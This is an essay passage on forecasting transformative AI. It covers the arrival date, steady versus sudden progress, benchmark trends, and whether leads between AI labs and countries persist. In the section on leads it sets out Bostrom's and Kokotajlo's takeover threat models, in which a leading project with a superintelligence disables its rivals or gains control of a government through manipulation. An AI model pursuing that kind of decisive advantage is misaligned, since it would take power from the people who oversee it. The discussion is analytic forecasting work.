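Rivals also have reasons to hide what they know, and MacIntyre points out that misleading a competitor usually misleads outside observers too. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) argues that for reasons like this no country can be justifiably confident of winning. A government doesn't know what its rivals have invented or stolen, and a new algorithm can make a lead in chips less useful. Drexler adds that as AI makes experiments cheaper, labs will try more unfamiliar designs, so the speed and direction of research will become harder to predict.

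Drexler is more confident about the long run, including the rough order in which some abilities will appear. He expects provably secure software first, because AI is already improving quickly at coding and at proving theorems. He expects a huge expansion of manufacturing later, since factories are harder to develop than software, and large-scale production of defensive weapons last, because it needs both the software and the manufacturing. He thinks fast progress could shorten the time between these steps without changing their order. This is a technology tree without dates, and it could still be missing a prerequisite or a shortcut.

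The steady total in the example also depends on advances adding up. If progress depends on one missing insight, there are no separate advances to average, and the date is as uncertain as the winner. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and people who extrapolate from inputs is about this. They think of progress as the sum of many improvements, while he thinks a single change of method can make the old calculation irrelevant.

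### Unpredictable does not mean slow

More uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive makes early dates more likely as well as late ones. People sometimes argue that it must be far away because nobody can forecast research, but that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 15 years. One is 80% sure the wait will be between 10 and 22.5 years. The other trusts the models less and gives a range of 5 to 45 years. If both use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of time, the first puts the chance of arrival within five years far below 1%, while the second gives a 10% chance of arrival within five years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 45.

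Yudkowsky thinks that AI will come eventually but that its timing can rarely be predicted more than about two years ahead. He still expected it sooner than Cotra did. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Yudkowsky expects it sooner because knowledge accumulates, so the computing power needed should fall over time, and three decades leave room for several changes of method. One of his imaginary opponents objects that if nobody knows whether Cotra's method would work at all, her date could be too early just as easily as too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He thinks estimates based on the brain are very weak evidence about the date. His belief that 2050 is too late comes from his own model, so someone could accept the first claim and reject the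 second.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also agree that uninvented technology is hard to predict and that it is prudent to avoid high confidence. Yet they put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at 0.4%. They reach this figure by multiplying the chances of ten events, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier events happen.

| Event by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
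| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
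| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Such a method is still fair if the list of steps leaves out no alternative routes and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They believe theirs meets both conditions. Yudkowsky would presumably deny that it meets the first, since he expects developers to find routes that forecasters don't know about.

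The 16% also depends partly on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Someone who found that estimate uninformative might replace the 16% with 60%, but the total would rise only to 1.5%. If all ten chances were 80%, the total would be 11%. The bar is very high, because the AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, cheaply and at scale. A system that met Karnofsky's definition by transforming science alone wouldn't need robots, and might not need to be cheap.

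## Does AI progress come steadily or in jumps?

The dispute between Yudkowsky and people who extrapolate from inputs is partly about how steady progress is. If progress is steady, a trend line gives a usable date for transformative AI, and the leading developer will probably stay ahead for a while because followers can only catch up gradually. If progress comes in jumps, the date depends mostly on when the next jump comes, and a latecomer that makes that jump can pass everyone at once.

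A trend can also break by getting steeper, without a jump. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the current pace. A one-off jump equal to six months of progress cuts the wait to nine and a half years, but doubling the pace cuts it to five.

### How well trends have predicted other technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests trend forecasts on 53 technologies with falling costs, from transistors and solar panels to polyester fiber and Japanese beer. Its model is Moore's law with shocks. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the trend continues from the higher-than-expected cost instead of returning to the old line.

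This gives a formula for how fast forecasts go wrong:

average squared error = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

Here τ is the number of years ahead, *m* is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used, and error is measured in units of the technology's typical yearly shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks accumulating over time. The τ²/*m* comes from estimating the trend slightly wrong and repeating that error every year. The fraction in front accounts for uncertainty about the size of the shocks.

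With five past changes, the formula gives a squared error of 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for one ten years ahead, which is 25 times as large. The typical error is therefore only five times as large at ten years, while the expected progress is ten times as large, so the trend is still useful for forecasting.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula fit well once they let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next. However, they chose 63% to match the errors, and a direct estimate from the cost records gave only about 25%. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

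The test makes trends look slightly more reliable than they are, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over their whole record. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. One of the 13 was nuclear power, which got more expensive.

A typical yearly shock was worth about half a year of progress for transistors but a year and a half for solar panels. The model's middle forecast was that solar panel prices would fall by about 80% between 2013 and 2030, with a 5% chance that they would not fall at all. Shocks can also change who leads. If Alder is one year ahead of Birch and both have the same trend but independent shocks, Birch will be ahead after four years about a quarter of the time with shocks like those for transistors, and about two-fifths of the time with shocks like those for solar panels.

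A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that better information about inputs improved forecasts very little. Forecasts based on how much of a product the industry had made were only slightly more accurate than those based on the date, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

### Jumps worth a century

The research group AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group measured a jump by how many years early the progress came. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to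 make the departure obvious.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 63 events that caused jumps equal to at least 10 years of progress. Only ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

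AI Impacts chose trends it thought were likely to contain jumps, so its figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Even so, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress in a typical trend.

Some of the jumps came from gradual progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how airplanes improved in speed and range for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. In other cases, the jump was the start of a faster trend. The highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward.

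The size of a jump can also depend on the curve the forecaster fits to past progress. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that better fits the sizes of British warships.

AI Impacts found no jump worth ten or more years of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the main contest in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison. But ten years is a very high threshold for AI, since a jump worth only nine months could decide which of two labs reaches a milestone first.

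### Two ways to measure AI's pace

A single test can't track AI progress for long, because models usually reach top scores within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines more than three dozen tests into one scale. When a model has taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, its results show how much harder the new one is, so even models that never took the same test can be compared. Each model needs at least four scores to be included. GPT-4 scores about 126, roughly 24 points below GPT-5.

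METR's time horizon compares models with people. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that a model with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

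Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with their METR colleagues and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Growing from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours would take under ten months at that rate, or about a year and a half at seven months per doubling.

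A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* reported growth this fast and argued that it would slow down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed as of November.

One model that seems far above the trend line is weak evidence of a jump, because measurements of single models are much less certain than the trend. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fast rate.

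### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. They are the best-measured break in AI's recent record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI and checked how well each one predicted later results. On three of the measures, including the Epoch index and METR's time horizon, the best choice was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. (For the time horizon, the line is straight on a logarithmic scale.)

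Epoch AI puts the old pace on the index at 6 points a year and the new one at 14. When the first reasoning models came out, the new trend line was already 4.7 points above the old one, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The steeper slope mattered more, because it added about 16 points over the next two years compared with the old pace.

Trend forecasts can fail badly. Someone who extended the old trend to August 2026 would have expected a top score of about 145. The best public model in Epoch's data by then scored 162, so the forecast would have been almost three years behind.

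Some smoothly accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as two straight lines, so Epoch can't say exactly how progress sped up. Developers also made several changes in the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, so Epoch can't separate their effects. The three measures that show a speedup rely heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth gives a model only five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Its results fit a steady rate of progress throughout, but Epoch has only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models.

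Epoch's trend for reasoning models implied a best score of about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% chance of a score between 166 and 176. A score of 166 would be about three months behind the trend, and 176 would be more than five months ahead. The range is probably too narrow for a long forecast, because it is calculated as if models scatter around a fixed line, while Farmer and Lafond found that shocks accumulate. It also doesn't account for another change of method as large as reasoning models.

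### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because the model was skilled at hacking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after the model appeared. The spike is some evidence of a jump in one ability, although disclosures also depend on how many people are looking for flaws.

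General measures give less support for a jump. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. In Epoch's data, Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview that Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5, only half a point above the trend. If Mythos Preview would have scored the same in April, it was two or three months ahead of the trend, well within Epoch's range.

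Anthropic's own progress, by contrast, sped up around October 2025, half a year before Mythos Preview. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on results for models the public had not seen. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

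The scores of public models alone don't settle whether progress sped up or jumped once. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year on Epoch's index from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then to Claude Fable 5, they gained about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period instead ends with Claude Opus 5, six weeks after Fable 5, the pace is only 1.4 times as fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line.

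Mythos Preview was therefore more likely an early product of a faster trend than a one-off jump. That trend is Anthropic's and may not be the whole field's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about five points below Epoch's trend in September 2025, and Fable 5 was slightly above it nine months later, so some of Anthropic's faster progress was catching up. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

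### Many small ideas or a few big ones

Steady progress could come from many small improvements or from a few big ideas. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by removing important innovations from small models and measuring the effect of each. The innovations they removed together accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

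Much of the rest came from the transformer, whose advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows as developers use more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of 6,930 once they included the switch to the transformer, which accounted for most of it.

Suppose a new design cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 3 at first, and that factor doubles each time developers scale up tenfold. After three such steps, the factor is 24. If each step takes two years, an index of algorithmic progress would show six years of steady improvement, even though the invention arrived all at once. A forecaster who mistook this for a stream of new ideas would wrongly expect it to continue even if developers stopped scaling up. A latecomer with few chips would also gain much less from the design than the largest labs.

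These results extrapolate from small experiments to much larger models, and they end in 2023, before reasoning models. The evidence from Anthropic is more recent but harder to check. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up. A big discovery, a hiring spree or new data might have started it, but METR did not think any of these could explain why it lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. That would suggest many continuing gains rather than one large one, but METR describes the 80% as very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

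### A smooth index with uneven parts

An index of AI progress can rise steadily even if each ability it measures improves in a sudden jump. For example, if an index averages ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and one ability goes from 0 to 100 every three months, the index rises by 10 points a quarter. A forecaster could predict the index perfectly without knowing whether the next ability will be writing legal contracts or designing viruses.

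Real models are uneven in a similar way. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models.

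AI is further behind on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous trend lines exaggerate progress on real work. From June to October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, and its researchers may have started giving their agents harder tasks.

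Conversely, steady improvement on individual steps can look like a jump in the ability to complete whole projects. If a project has 20 steps and one failure ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the project 12% of the time. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Someone who tracked only project completion would see the AI go from nearly useless to fairly dependable while its reliability on each step rose by nine percentage points.

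Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale used to measure it, as does the size of capability gaps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where every degree is the same amount of warming. It therefore isn't clear what it would mean for one model to be a bigger advance than another. This is a serious problem for claims about capability in general, but less serious for forecasts of when AI will complete a particular task, because the date doesn't depend on the scale.

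Tracking the parts separately helps with forecasts like that. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time to send a weapon between continents from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this, because rockets were improving faster than planes and any rocket with enough range would have to be much faster than a plane. An AI forecaster could likewise list the abilities a milestone requires and track the one improving most slowly, which for automated AI research may be the judgment that METR found lacking.

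## Do leads last, shrink or grow?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that American labs can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian found in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that officials and analysts in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough. The answer depends on how leads change over time. Some forecasters think a lead of a few months could become permanent once AI starts improving very quickly. Others expect it to fade as rivals copy or reinvent what the leader has.

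### How a few months could be decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it take over the world. He first looks at past technology races. The United States and the Soviet Union built the atomic bomb 49 months apart, the hydrogen bomb 36 months apart, and missiles with several independently aimed warheads 60 months apart. For satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, the gap was one to four months. Bostrom concludes that rivals in important technology projects typically finish between a few months and a few years apart.

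He then compares these gaps with how long takeoff might last. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none will be far ahead.

If takeoff is of intermediate length, the leader may or may not end up far ahead. Suppose Alder's takeoff lasts a year and Birch starts six months later. Each project's AI needs nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to become superintelligent. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, Alder has a superintelligence in month 12, while Birch still depends mainly on human researchers until month 15. Bostrom thinks Alder could use that time to disable its rivals. He also expects an AI project to leak less than a human one, because AI systems don't become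 disgruntled employees whom a rival can hire or bribe.

A lag of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a leader seven months ahead can complete tasks twice as long as its follower can. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, the leader can complete tasks about 3.8 times as long. If the leader's horizon were 27 hours, the follower's would then be about 7 hours instead of 13.5. If horizons doubled every month, the leader's would be 128 times as long as the follower's.

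None of these factors measures power, and the step from being far ahead to dominating everyone is the weakest part of the argument. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't take over the world. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter, readers disagree about whether it could have. One suggests that America could have won by bombing Soviet cities early. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry.

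The guide includes an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that new technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive, so the objection weakens as AI budgets grow.

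One reader answered that a project might only need to outmatch the world's armies, or could steal what it needed. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to seize a very successful firm than to be defeated by it. Grace added that if a company sells its AI to many customers, the AI could outperform all of humanity without giving any single owner control.

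### When takeoff takes years

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a much slower takeoff could still let one project dominate. In his view, a 30-year technological lead has usually been overwhelming since the Industrial Revolution began. Iron steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as 30 years was then. Technology companies often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in a slower takeoff, at 30% or more.

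*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains a mistake that Kokotajlo found in the argument a few months later. The argument assumed that a leader could keep the same lead, measured in time, while everyone sped up. In an invented example, Alder has 300 secret ideas that Birch lacks.

| | Before the speed-up | After a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas Birch gains in a year | 100 | 1,000 |
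| Alder's secret ideas | 300 | 300 |
| Alder's lead | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| Lead Alder needs in order to dominate | 30 years | 3 years |

The speed-up divides both the lead Alder needs and the lead it has by ten. To stay three years ahead, Alder would need 3,000 secret ideas. Collecting them is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead at the old pace.

The mistake matters because most ideas are public. If every developer kept all its discoveries secret, Alder's stock of secrets would grow faster as its research sped up, and Birch would stay three years behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. When nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research moves both developers forward, and the gap in time shrinks.

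Kokotajlo still thinks leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common and, if they lasted, would be decisive in a takeoff like this. A single company that did about 30% of the relevant research at the start would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. It also wouldn't need to defeat a government in a war if it could gain control of one by lobbying and manipulation. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a follower can get from others.

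### How followers catch up

Falling costs let followers repeat what leaders have done. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). If costs always fell at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind, and one with a third would be about one year behind.

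Cheaper training doesn't shorten these lags, though, because the leader benefits too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level, from a "performance effect", which lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money. By the time the follower can afford the old model, the leader has a better one. The follower gains ground only if its budget grows faster than the leader's or if the leader's performance nears the maximum possible. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left leaders little room to improve. Leaders in general-purpose AI have raised their spending. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than 20 times as much as GPT-3.

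AI labs used to spread ideas quickly by publishing them, but they now publish less. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that better methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. This probably helps American labs catch up with one another more than it helps Chinese labs catch up. Research cited by Qian followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. But even a few people can bring a lot of knowledge with them, and the head of Moonshot AI, one of China's leading labs, had returned from the United States.

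Distillation, or training on the answers of a leader's model, can also help followers, though several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. It helps most when a follower is well behind, because a developer that has caught up has no better model to copy.

Theft could in principle wipe out a lead overnight. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project but still got the bomb four years after the United States, partly because it had to build the factories. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen AI model immediately, without building a factory. Some developers give their models away by releasing the weights.

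#### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on September 12, 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months later. Measured from the full version of o1, which came out on December 17, the delay was only five weeks. But R1 hadn't quite caught up with that version. It scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for o1. Alibaba's Qwen3 had passed o1 by late July 2025, about seven months after o1's release. (These scores come from different editions of the index, which can disagree by a point or two.)

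So followers needed about four months to reproduce the method and about seven to match the result. They may have needed longer to make something equally useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but people did use the Chinese models of mid-2026 for it.

#### Why a lead can settle at a fixed length

A simple model shows how copying can stop a lead from growing without eliminating it. Suppose Birch would advance at half Alder's speed without copying, and copying closes 7% of the gap each month. When the lead is seven months, Birch loses half a month's progress each month through slower research and gains about the same amount by copying, so the lead barely changes. A longer lead would shrink and a shorter one would grow.

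| Birch's speed without copying, compared with Alder's | Share of the gap that copying closes each month | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7 months |
| 50% | 3.5% | 14 months |
| 25% | 7% | 11 months |
| 95% | 7% | Under 1 month |

These changes are slow. If Alder used better security to halve the copying, its lead would grow toward 14 months but would still be under ten months after a year.

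If research sped up tenfold for both and the rate of copying stayed the same, the lead would still settle at seven months, but those months would contain ten times as much progress. Kokotajlo expected something like this, because spies and people who change jobs are still human and may not speed up as much as AI research does. The last row, where public research lets Birch advance nearly as fast as Alder, is closer to the case that made Kokotajlo withdraw the argument.

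### Measured leads

American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The lag has shrunk a lot over a longer period. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as having been up to five years behind.

Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the question of whether China had caught up with the US. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that the model trailed the US frontier by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index, but by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

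Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have also stayed a few months behind closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated 4.4 months from time horizons in September, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. For hacking and defending computer systems, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag of six to seven months by comparing the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models.

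| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Open and closed models, Epoch index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
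| Open and closed models, time horizon | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Open and closed models, cyber tests | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

All of these lags are backward-looking.

Leads between American companies are much shorter. In Epoch AI's data, Google took first place from OpenAI on November 18, 2025, lost it on December 11, regained it on February 19, 2026, and lost it again on March 5. After the first change, the margins were about a point or less, smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. An earlier edition of the index put OpenAI's December model two points below Google's, so a revision changed which company had been ahead.

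The same thing happened on the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn of 2026. After the tie in September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was in first place when a new version of the index came out on October 28. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it at about the same time, and Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November.

Some changes in first place are due only to release timing. If two equally good labs each release a model every two months, one month apart, first place will change hands every month even though neither lab is really ahead.

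### Why the measures disagree

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put China's AI gap with the US at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores behind this figure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, and Anthropic's model got 83.4. The gap was much wider on the new Artificial Analysis index, where an updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 later that month, or 55% of the leader's 58.

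The choice of tests explains much of the difference. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that 60% of the new index's weight rests on private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't prepare for as easily as public ones. The best open model was three points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one, or 26 counting only models whose weights people could already download. Because the models themselves hadn't changed, the larger gap suggests that followers had tuned theirs to public tests. But the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so it partly measures different skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still beat every American model on one of the coding tests.

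Gaps also differ between subjects. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A week earlier, it had ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index.

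Percentages add further confusion. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from ratings based on people's choices between two models' answers, and the underlying difference was 39 points. On the usual formula for such ratings, people prefer the better model with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So people chose the American model about 56% of the time, which is a real but small advantage. The 2.7% means very little, because the scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to about 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to more than 8%, but all the predictions would stay the same. LiveBench does have a true zero, but its 3% also depends on the framing, since DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's.

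Converting a gap into months avoids this problem, but the result depends on how fast the frontier was moving. Epoch AI found that open models were eight points behind the frontier on average in early 2026. That was a lag of about four months, because the frontier had gained more than nine points in the five months to late April. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, the same gap would be a lag of seven months.

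A measured lag also doesn't reflect the hardware needed to run a model. Mozilla's figures are for models that companies host in data centers. Its suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, so most people who can legally download the model can't run it.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Public rankings compare release dates, but a lab may have a model for months before releasing one like it. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from February 24, 2026. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, in June, three and a half months later.

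The lag between two labs' internal models equals the lag between their public releases, plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower does. If a Chinese lab is five months behind in public and releases its models after one month, while its American rival waits 3.5 months, the internal lag is 7.5 months. If both wait equally long, the internal and public lags are the same. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the lag.

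Scaling01 also suspected in July that Kimi K3 looked so close only because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their next models, and predicted that those models would end talk of China catching up. Both companies had released the new models by September, but the gap on the old Artificial Analysis index was still only three points. It became large only when the tests changed, so whether the prediction was right depends on which version of the index one trusts.

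Hidden models matter most to Bostrom's argument, because a lab that was starting to pull away from its rivals might keep its best model for its own research. Outsiders would then see an ordinary race among older models.

### What each side expects next

Some trends suggest that leads will fade, but the projections vary with the estimates and indexes used. A Mozilla report found that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in the second half of 2027. Mozilla promotes open software, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. If the time horizons of closed models are instead doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's newer estimate for the frontier suggests, open models are slowly falling behind. Scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index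 show China passing America in late 2027, while the lines for the Epoch index never cross.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that China's lag could grow to nine months. The American government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. The best Chinese model then scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

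A lead could also last as an economic advantage. RAND has modelled how differences in technology, hardware and the use of AI can reinforce one another until a temporary lead becomes durable. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that a country might win by deploying AI more widely and building more infrastructure, even while its rival's models catch up. Both are models of how economies might behave, not measurements. But closed models took 96% of the revenue on one marketplace for AI models between May and September 2025, when open models were only about three months behind. A short technical lead can therefore coincide with a very large commercial one.

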